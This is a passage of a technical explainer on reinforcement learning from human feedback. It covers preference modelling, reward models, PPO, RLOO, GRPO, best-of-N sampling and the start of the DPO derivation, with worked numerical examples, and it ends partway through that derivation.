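# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: separate reward models and rewards defined by the policy

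## Turning human comparisons into a training goal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which answers are better. Developers apply it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that now follow pre-training: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

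Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through these later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

RLHF suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can write down. For example, most readers can pick the more helpful of two answers, though nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Turning those choices into an objective that a computer can maximise requires a model of how people choose and a limit on how far training may move the language model from its starting point.

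### The language model as a policy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

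In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model fits this definition, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action, so the model being trained is called the policy.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of this approach for summarising text. The training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it trains the model to imitate sloppy demonstrations as well as good ones. The demonstrations also include no examples of what to avoid.

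Developers then use two copies of the fine-tuned model. They continue training one as the policy and freeze the other as the reference policy, written π_ref, so they can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

### Why people compare answers and do not score them

The case for asking people for comparisons rather than scores rests mainly on what people can do reliably. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the same difficulty with absolute scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They also removed human inconsistency by using a simulated judge that knew the true score. On simulated robots, learning from the judge's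 comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

A preference pair records a prompt and two answers to it, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy. The pair doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is or why it was chosen.

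Pairs can also come from questions about more than two answers. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Its labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labels are noisy however they are collected, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

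### The Bradley–Terry model

Training needs a number for each answer, and the data hold only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, so people should prefer A about 73 times in 100. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability of a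 win.

(That 73% is a different quantity from the labellers' 73% agreement. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, two independent labellers would agree only about 61% of the time, since 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61.)

One justification for the Bradley–Terry formula comes from the economics of choice. Suppose a person perceives each answer's reward plus some random error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the formula gives the exact probability that the person picks each answer.

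Training fits the rewards to the data by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. In the worked case, the loss is about 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B, so a surprising choice changes the rewards more than an expected one.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as rewards of 2 and 1, and adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The reward function therefore cannot be uniquely determined from the data, and a reward of 5 on one prompt is not comparable with a reward of 3 on another. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards until the human-written summaries averaged zero. Scale does affect the predictions, since doubling the rewards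 from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the preference probability to 0.88.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways in which real preferences violate the model. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. People also differ from one another, so a 73% preference for A might mean that everyone leans mildly towards it, or that 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. In addition, people sometimes choose carelessly, even when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

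### The KL-regularised objective

With a reward to hand, one could simply train the policy to collect as much of it as possible. The trouble is that the reward is an estimate, and a dependable one only for answers like those that people have compared. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of answers that the policy produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The effective reward for a single answer is its original reward minus β times that log-ratio, so an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy receives a penalty of about 2.3β.

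The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given movement away from the reference policy. Under the best policy for this objective, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to check their results. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to just two answers, with rewards 2 and 1.

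| β | Best policy's probability for the better answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 52% |
| 1 | about 73% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% |

A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, so it learns little from the preferences. A small β lets the policy put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which reduces variety and is dangerous when the reward is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies at a range of β values and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the learned reward was negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

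The KL penalty can also preserve qualities that people aren't asked to judge. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, just as it doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. Adding 100, for example, raises every policy's expected reward for that prompt by 100, because each policy's probabilities sum to one, and it leaves the KL term unchanged, because that term doesn't contain the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves both results, and its method depends on them.

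### On-policy, online and offline

On-policy data are answers sampled from the policy being trained. Training is online if it keeps collecting such answers as the policy changes, and offline if it uses a fixed dataset.

The terms "online" and "offline" can be ambiguous because answers and human labels may be collected at different times. A developer may stop collecting labels, fit a reward model to the existing ones, and then have the policy generate new answers for that model to score. The answers are on-policy, though the labels were all collected earlier. Ziegler and colleagues call this arrangement offline, referring to the labels. Below, both terms describe the answers on which the policy trains.

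Relying on old labels can hurt training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the learned reward captured just part of the goal. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. In language tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found no benefit from fresh labels for style, but in summarisation labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels on roughly two thirds of the texts. Collecting labels during training made the software fragile and the labellers' work hard to check, so Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a batch of labels, training, and then collecting the next batch from the improved policy.

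### How the approach became standard

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to modern neural networks in 2017, though not to language. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and needed judgments on less than 1% of what the agent did. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its style. Summarisation took 60,000 and went less well, because the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers took this as a warning, because the labellers had probably relied on checking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge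 accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 with larger models, labels collected in batches and much closer supervision of the labellers. Their policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size with only supervised training did so in 43%. They also released 64,832 comparisons. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained a reward model on comparisons, and finally ran reinforcement learning against that model using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed, and Lambert credits RLHF with making its success possible.

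### One objective, two kinds of reward

All four of these projects trained a second network to supply the reward, but the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL-regularised objective only require a function that assigns a number to a prompt and an answer. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues defined that function using the policy itself. In their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward of an answer is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Training on preference pairs adjusts the policy directly.

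A developer can use a second model as the reward or define the reward as a function of the policy. A second model can score new answers throughout training, but it requires training another network and running an awkward reinforcement-learning stage. Basic DPO needs only the fixed pairs. It is less clear whether the choice also affects the quality of the finished policy, and proofs and experiments have supported different conclusions.

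Authors also disagree on names. Rafailov and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Raheja and Pochhi use "RLHF" only for the procedure that fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, and they treat DPO as something else. Lambert counts DPO and its relatives among the stages of RLHF. From here on, "RLHF" has the wider meaning and covers both routes from human preferences to a trained policy. Two-stage RLHF trains a separate reward model, which many papers call an explicit reward model, and then optimises the policy against it. A direct alignment method, such as DPO, trains the policy on preference data through a policy-defined reward, which the same papers call an implicit reward.

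## Training a separate reward model and optimising a policy against it

Two-stage RLHF needs a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually start from a language model, most often the supervised fine-tuned one, and change its output layer.

### From language model to reward model

As a language model processes text, it turns each token and everything before it into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Its last layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products:

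r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The head uses the last token because a language model processes text from left to right, so no earlier hidden state reflects the complete answer.

Training runs both answers of a preference pair through the network and minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, written here with y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one:

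L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The constant b cancels out. The strength of each correction is 1 − σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), which is about 0.05 if the chosen answer already leads by 3 points and about 0.95 if it trails by 3. Each correction passes through the head into the layers below, so the whole network changes.

Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the preference data to avoid overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting even within one pass. When a labeller ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so shuffling all the pairs together made the network train on the same answer up to eight times. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step and averaged their losses. The network then processed each answer only once, which took much less computation, and it predicted new comparisons much better.

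Some developers change the loss to use more of what labellers report. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in rewards, which trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between two answers when the labeller's preference was stronger. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk with scale. The early Starling models used a loss over whole rankings, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best of the rest, and so on. With only two answers, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. Neither variant has become standard.

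Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of people who supplied none of its training data. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new labellers and 72.4% for those whose data had trained the model. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another. The model still mispredicted roughly three choices in ten, and the policy's training depends on its scores.

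### Scoring outcomes and steps

A scalar reward model like this one needs only one network pass per answer. The preference pairs account for most of the expense. Lambert's teaching code, a current example, trains a small scalar model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a long piece of reasoning, though, a single score at the end doesn't show where the reasoning failed.

For problems with a definite answer, developers can train the reward model on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model's head estimates, at every token, the probability that the finished answer will be correct. During training, every token gets the answer's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. These labels are easy to produce when an answer key exists, and they don't require pairs of answers to compare. However, a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, which is then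 also labelled 1.

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Annotators mark every step as sound or unsound, and the network gives a probability pᵢ at the end of step i. With labels zᵢ of 1 or 0, the loss for one solution is

L = −Σᵢ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Some versions add a third label for neutral steps. Developers who want one score for the whole solution must choose how to combine the step scores. If five steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is a fairly high 0.77, while the minimum is 0.2. The minimum is more sensible if one bad step ruins a proof. A process model can also guide a search, because a program can abandon a line of reasoning as soon as a step scores badly.

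The labels are the most expensive part, because a ten-step solution needs ten judgements from someone who can follow the argument. Developers can avoid that work by sampling several continuations from an intermediate step and checking how many reach the right answer. This takes a lot of sampling, and it measures the chance of success from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. The chance can be high after a wrong step if the model tends to correct the mistake later.

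Lambert's code includes small examples of an outcome model for GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and a process model that uses PRM800K (a dataset of step labels).

### Reward models that write a judgement first

A generative reward model keeps its ordinary output layer and writes its assessment as text. It is often an existing chat model given suitable instructions. With one influential prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the model compares two answers to a question on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It writes a short explanation and then a verdict, which may be a tie.

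Developers can use such a judge without collecting preference pairs, and they can change its criteria by editing a paragraph. They can also read its explanation, though a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict depended on it.

Running the judge takes more computation. An explanation of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes of the network, one for each token, while a scalar model takes one pass. Four answers need four scores from a scalar model, but they make six pairs for a judge that compares two at a time, and twelve judgements if it sees each pair in both orders to guard against a bias towards whichever answer comes first. Lambert finds that generative models still tend to score lower than the older kind on benchmarks for reward models, so the extra computation may not always help.

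Researchers also use these judges to compare finished policies. For example, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) used the 72-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*.

### Replacing human labels with a model's

The same kind of judge can produce training data. A developer samples two answers to a prompt, gives them to the judge with instructions, and records the winner as chosen and the loser as rejected. These pairs have the same format as human ones, so the developer can train a scalar reward model on them with the same loss. The slow written judgements are then needed only to build the dataset, and the fast scalar model is used during reinforcement learning. UltraFeedback was built this way, with GPT-4 as the judge.

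When a model compares the answers, people still decide what counts as a good one by writing the model's instructions. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, takes these instructions from a written list of principles. The main attraction is lower cost, because human comparisons are expensive and a developer can have a model produce a new batch whenever the policy changes.

The judge's biases also affect the labels. The MT-Bench prompt includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, each of which is a known source of error in verdicts. Developers can test for order bias by swapping the two answers, and discard pairs whose verdict changes. Length bias is harder to detect because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. If the judge favours long answers, a reward model that fits its labels perfectly will favour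 them as well.

### How a score changes the policy

With a reward model in place, training has to raise the expected score of the policy's answers. It can't simply adjust the answer until the score improves, because an answer consists of discrete tokens that the policy samples at random. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of whole answers instead. Write R(y) for the reward of answer y and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. Then

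∇E[R] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y|x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The second equality holds because ∇log π = ∇π / π. The last expression is an average over the policy's answers, so the REINFORCE algorithm estimates it by sampling a few answers and scoring them. It then raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward.

The raw estimates are very noisy. If every answer to a prompt scores between 101 and 102, training strongly raises the probability of every sampled answer, so which answers gain depends mostly on which were sampled. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, leaves the advantage, which is how much better or worse the answer is than expected.

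The baseline doesn't bias the estimate as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer. The average of ∇log π over the policy's answers equals the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and subtracting such a baseline has no effect on average. PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage and limit each update.

### One iteration of PPO

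Proximal policy optimization keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come.

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, which need no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts from OpenAI's customers. The policy generates an answer to each prompt, and the program stores the probability of every token the policy sampled. The reward model then scores each finished answer.

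Next, the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Each token receives a reward of −β log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer. For example, if β = 0.1 and a three-token answer has a score of 2 and log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, the token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 1.93, which total 1.90.

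The value model turns these rewards into advantages. It is another network of the same general design as the reward model, with a head that gives a number at every token. Ouyang and colleagues initialised theirs from the reward model. At each point in an answer it predicts the total reward from there to the end, after KL charges. The simplest advantage for a token is its own reward plus the change in that prediction:

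Aₜ = rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

Suppose the value model predicts 1.5 before the first token, 1.4 before the second and 1.7 before the third. No reward remains after the last token, so the final prediction is 0.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.23 |

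The advantages sum to 0.40, which is the total reward of 1.90 minus the initial prediction of 1.5. The second token gets most of the credit because the predicted reward rose when the policy chose it. These advantages depend on the value model's predictions, which may be poor, especially early in training, so in practice PPO uses generalized advantage estimation. This adds to each token's advantage the later ones, multiplied by λ, λ² and so on. Setting λ = 0 gives the advantages in the table above. Setting λ = 1 gives the reward that actually followed minus the prediction, or 0.40, 0.55 and 0.23. These estimates rely less on the value model but are noisier.

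The last step changes the policy. For each token, let ρₜ be its probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min[ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. Suppose a token's old probability was 0.10 and its advantage is 0.5. Raising the probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. At 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, so the unclipped term is 0.65 and the clipped term is 0.60. The minimum is 0.60 and stays constant as the probability rises further, so the token's contribution to the gradient is zero.

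Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is −0.5 but the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, perhaps as a side effect of other updates, the unclipped term is −0.65 and the clipped term is −0.60. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a slope, so training can bring the probability back down. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective, because it can understate the gain from a change but never overstate it.

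On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Developers commonly make one to four updates on the same batch before they sample new answers. Meanwhile, the value model trains on the observed rewards to improve its next predictions.

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their model worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They mixed the PPO updates with updates that raised the probability of pre-training text, which greatly reduced these declines without making labellers like the answers less.

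### Two limits on the same policy

PPO restrains the policy in two ways. The KL penalty discourages it from moving away from the reference policy, which never changes, and clipping limits how far it moves from the policy that generated the latest batch. These two policies are nearly the same early in training but far apart later. He and colleagues argue that having to stay close to both then rules out good answers that a single limit would allow.

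To fix this, they use two KL penalties, one for each policy, with a coefficient α that sets their relative weight. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty against a blend of the two policies, and that this blend changes during training. They compared the method with standard PPO on a helpfulness task, using 1,000 test prompts. The Qwen judge preferred the policy trained with standard PPO to the starting model 81% of the time. This rose to 88% with two KL penalties, and to 90% when they also kept the clipping. In direct comparisons, the modified versions beat standard PPO 59% and 60% of the time.

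Part of the gain could come from letting the policy move further from the starting model. But the modified versions also earned more reward than standard PPO at the same KL divergence. That reward comes from a learned model, so a rise in it may be over-optimisation, in which the score improves while the answers get worse. The judge's verdicts are better evidence, but they come from one model on one task.

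### Dropping the value model: RLOO and GRPO

The value model supplies a baseline. The program can get one with fewer computing resources by having the policy answer the same prompt several times and comparing each answer's score with the others.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline. With K answers, the advantage of answer k is

Aₖ = rₖ − (sum of the other scores) / (K − 1)

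Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, with an average of 3.5, so the standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.87.

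| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

Both methods make the answer that scored 6 more likely and the answers that scored 1 and 2 less likely, and do not push the average answer either way. A score of 3 would have a positive advantage in a group with a lower average.

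Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantages are the RLOO ones multiplied by (K − 1)/K, which is three quarters here. The division has a larger effect. If the four scores were 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06, the RLOO advantages would shrink a hundredfold, to between −0.027 and 0.04, but the GRPO advantages would not change. GRPO therefore updates the policy just as strongly on a prompt where the scores barely differ as on one where they differ widely. That keeps the size of updates steady from prompt to prompt, but when the scores come from a learned model, a gap of 0.05 may be only error. If all four scores are identical, neither method gets a learning signal from the prompt.

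RLOO and GRPO also update the policy differently. RLOO uses the plain REINFORCE update and subtracts the KL penalty for the whole answer from the answer's score before calculating advantages. GRPO uses PPO's clipped ratio and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. In the version Zeng and colleagues describe, GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so each token of a 100-token answer has four times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one with the same advantage. Lambert notes that this averaging comes from common practice, not from a formal derivation.

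RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a good essay contains one false sentence, that sentence gets the same positive advantage as the rest. They rely on other samples to correct the mistake, since essays without the false sentence should score higher on average. PPO can in principle do better because its advantages vary from token to token, but only if the value model's predictions are accurate enough.

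Zeng and colleagues recount an argument for the simpler methods, which is that PPO's cautious updates make sense where gradient estimates are very noisy, but the estimates in language model fine-tuning aren't noisy enough to justify them. Lambert is less concerned about the choice of algorithm. He says developers can tune many of these algorithms to fit a given task and can combine them, for example by using RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipping, and he thinks the data matter most.

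GRPO can use scores from any source, not only a learned reward model, and has become especially popular with programs that check mathematical answers. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, point out that while human preference data come already sorted into chosen and rejected answers, GRPO sorts the policy's own answers into those above and below average. Their variant, f-GRPO, treats these two groups as samples from a better and a worse distribution, and trains the policy to separate them. It beat GRPO in their tests on mathematical reasoning.

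### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With the four answers above, the user would see the one that scored 6. If a policy gives an excellent answer one time in ten, at least one of 16 samples will be excellent about 81% of the time, but the user will see an excellent answer only if the reward model scores one highest.

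The policy's parameters never change, so there is no training run to go wrong and a developer can replace the reward model quickly. However, the system must generate and score N answers for every question it receives.

Best-of-N has no KL penalty, but N limits how far the outputs can drift from the original policy. If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.64 for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Each further doubling of N adds less than 0.7, so large departures from the original policy soon require an impractical number of samples.

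In rejection sampling, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones with the ordinary supervised loss. This trains the improvement from selecting the best answers into the policy, so afterwards it needs to generate only one answer per prompt. The developer can repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

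The answers kept for training should be chosen by comparing answers to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry rewards aren't comparable across prompts, so pooling all the answers and keeping the highest scores could fill the training set with answers to whichever prompts happen to have high scores.

Keeping only the winner also discards information. In the example, training would copy the answer that scored 6 and learn nothing from the other three, whereas RLOO would push two of them down. He and colleagues propose a middle course, which they call dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). It fine-tunes on all the sampled answers but gives each one a weight of

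(π₀ / πₜ)^α × exp(A / β)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, πₜ is the one that produced the answers, and A is the advantage. In the first round the two policies are identical, so the first factor is 1. Using the group mean of 3 as the baseline, the four answers have advantages of −2, −1, 0 and 3. With β = 1, the best answer gets about 93% of the total weight, which is close to rejection sampling. With β = 10 it gets about 33%, not much more than an equal share. In the DAR paper's experiments, DAR outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with. Because all the weights are positive, DAR lowers a bad answer's probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of other answers.

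### What a separate scorer makes possible

All these methods need scores for answers that no person has seen. The reward model can score any number of them, so InstructGPT could be trained on 31,000 unlabelled prompts. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved answers from supervised models. Fewer involved answers from PPO policies, the kind that the reward model had to score during reinforcement learning.

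The same reward model can also serve several policies. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They also used reward scores to choose the final version of their supervised models. Judging by the usual loss, these models began to overfit after one pass over the example answers, but reward scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes, so the researchers trained for 16. To find the best introductory prompt for the original GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the team used the reward model to choose among them.

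Developers can examine a reward model before training a policy on it. They can measure its accuracy on comparisons left out of its training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did with their five groups of labellers, or test it on pairs of answers designed to expose a particular fault. Lambert lists public benchmarks that test reward models on mathematics, several languages and text with typing errors. If a misspelt word lowers an otherwise perfect answer's score by several points, a developer can find the fault quickly and retrain the model, instead of having to infer it from a finished policy's behaviour.

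The reward model can be smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. Using the smaller reward model saved a lot of computation. It also avoided the instability that could occur when training a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which made a model of that size a poor starting point for the value model.

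## Deriving a reward from the policy: direct preference optimization

Two-stage RLHF needs PPO or a similar algorithm because nobody can directly compute the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty for a real language model, even though a formula for it exists. In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. They then trained the policy so that this reward fits people's choices. Their derivation has four steps.

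### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The KL-regularised objective is then the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Maximising this is the same as dividing it by −β and minimising the result, which is log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside a single logarithm:

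log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The average of this expression is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution. Its sum over all possible answers is some number Z, called the partition function, which usually differs from 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Written in terms of π*, the original objective equals

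β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on the policy being trained, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The only optimal policy is therefore π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that the objective is strictly concave and so has a single maximum.

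The formula is older than DPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

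For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1.

| Answer | Reward | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π* / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. This policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323, so its value on the objective is 1.027, which is log Z. The reference policy's value is 0.7. A policy that always gave answer C would get a reward of 2 but have a penalty of 1.609, so its value would be 0.391.

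With a real model, the sum has far too many terms to compute directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, and Z includes a term for each. Even with a trained reward model, estimating Z takes a lot of computation, so the formula alone doesn't give developers a usable policy.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

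r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term measures how much more or less probable the answer is under the best policy than under the reference policy. The second is the same for every answer to the prompt and equals the reward at which an answer's probability is the same under both policies. In the example it is 1.027, so answer B, with a reward of 1, becomes slightly less probable. Adding 1.027 to each log-ratio in the table recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Even without that constant, the log-ratios of neighbouring answers differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

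The same equation applies to a policy that nobody has optimised. Take any policy π and define the reward of an answer as

r̂(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

For this reward, π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) equals π(y). These probabilities sum to 1, so Z = 1 and the optimal policy is π itself. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own policy-defined reward. DPO avoids the reinforcement-learning stage because fitting this reward to the preference data also gives the policy that is optimal for it.

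### Substituting into the Bradley–Terry model

The reward formula still contains Z, which nobody can compute. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the formula for both answers gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)))

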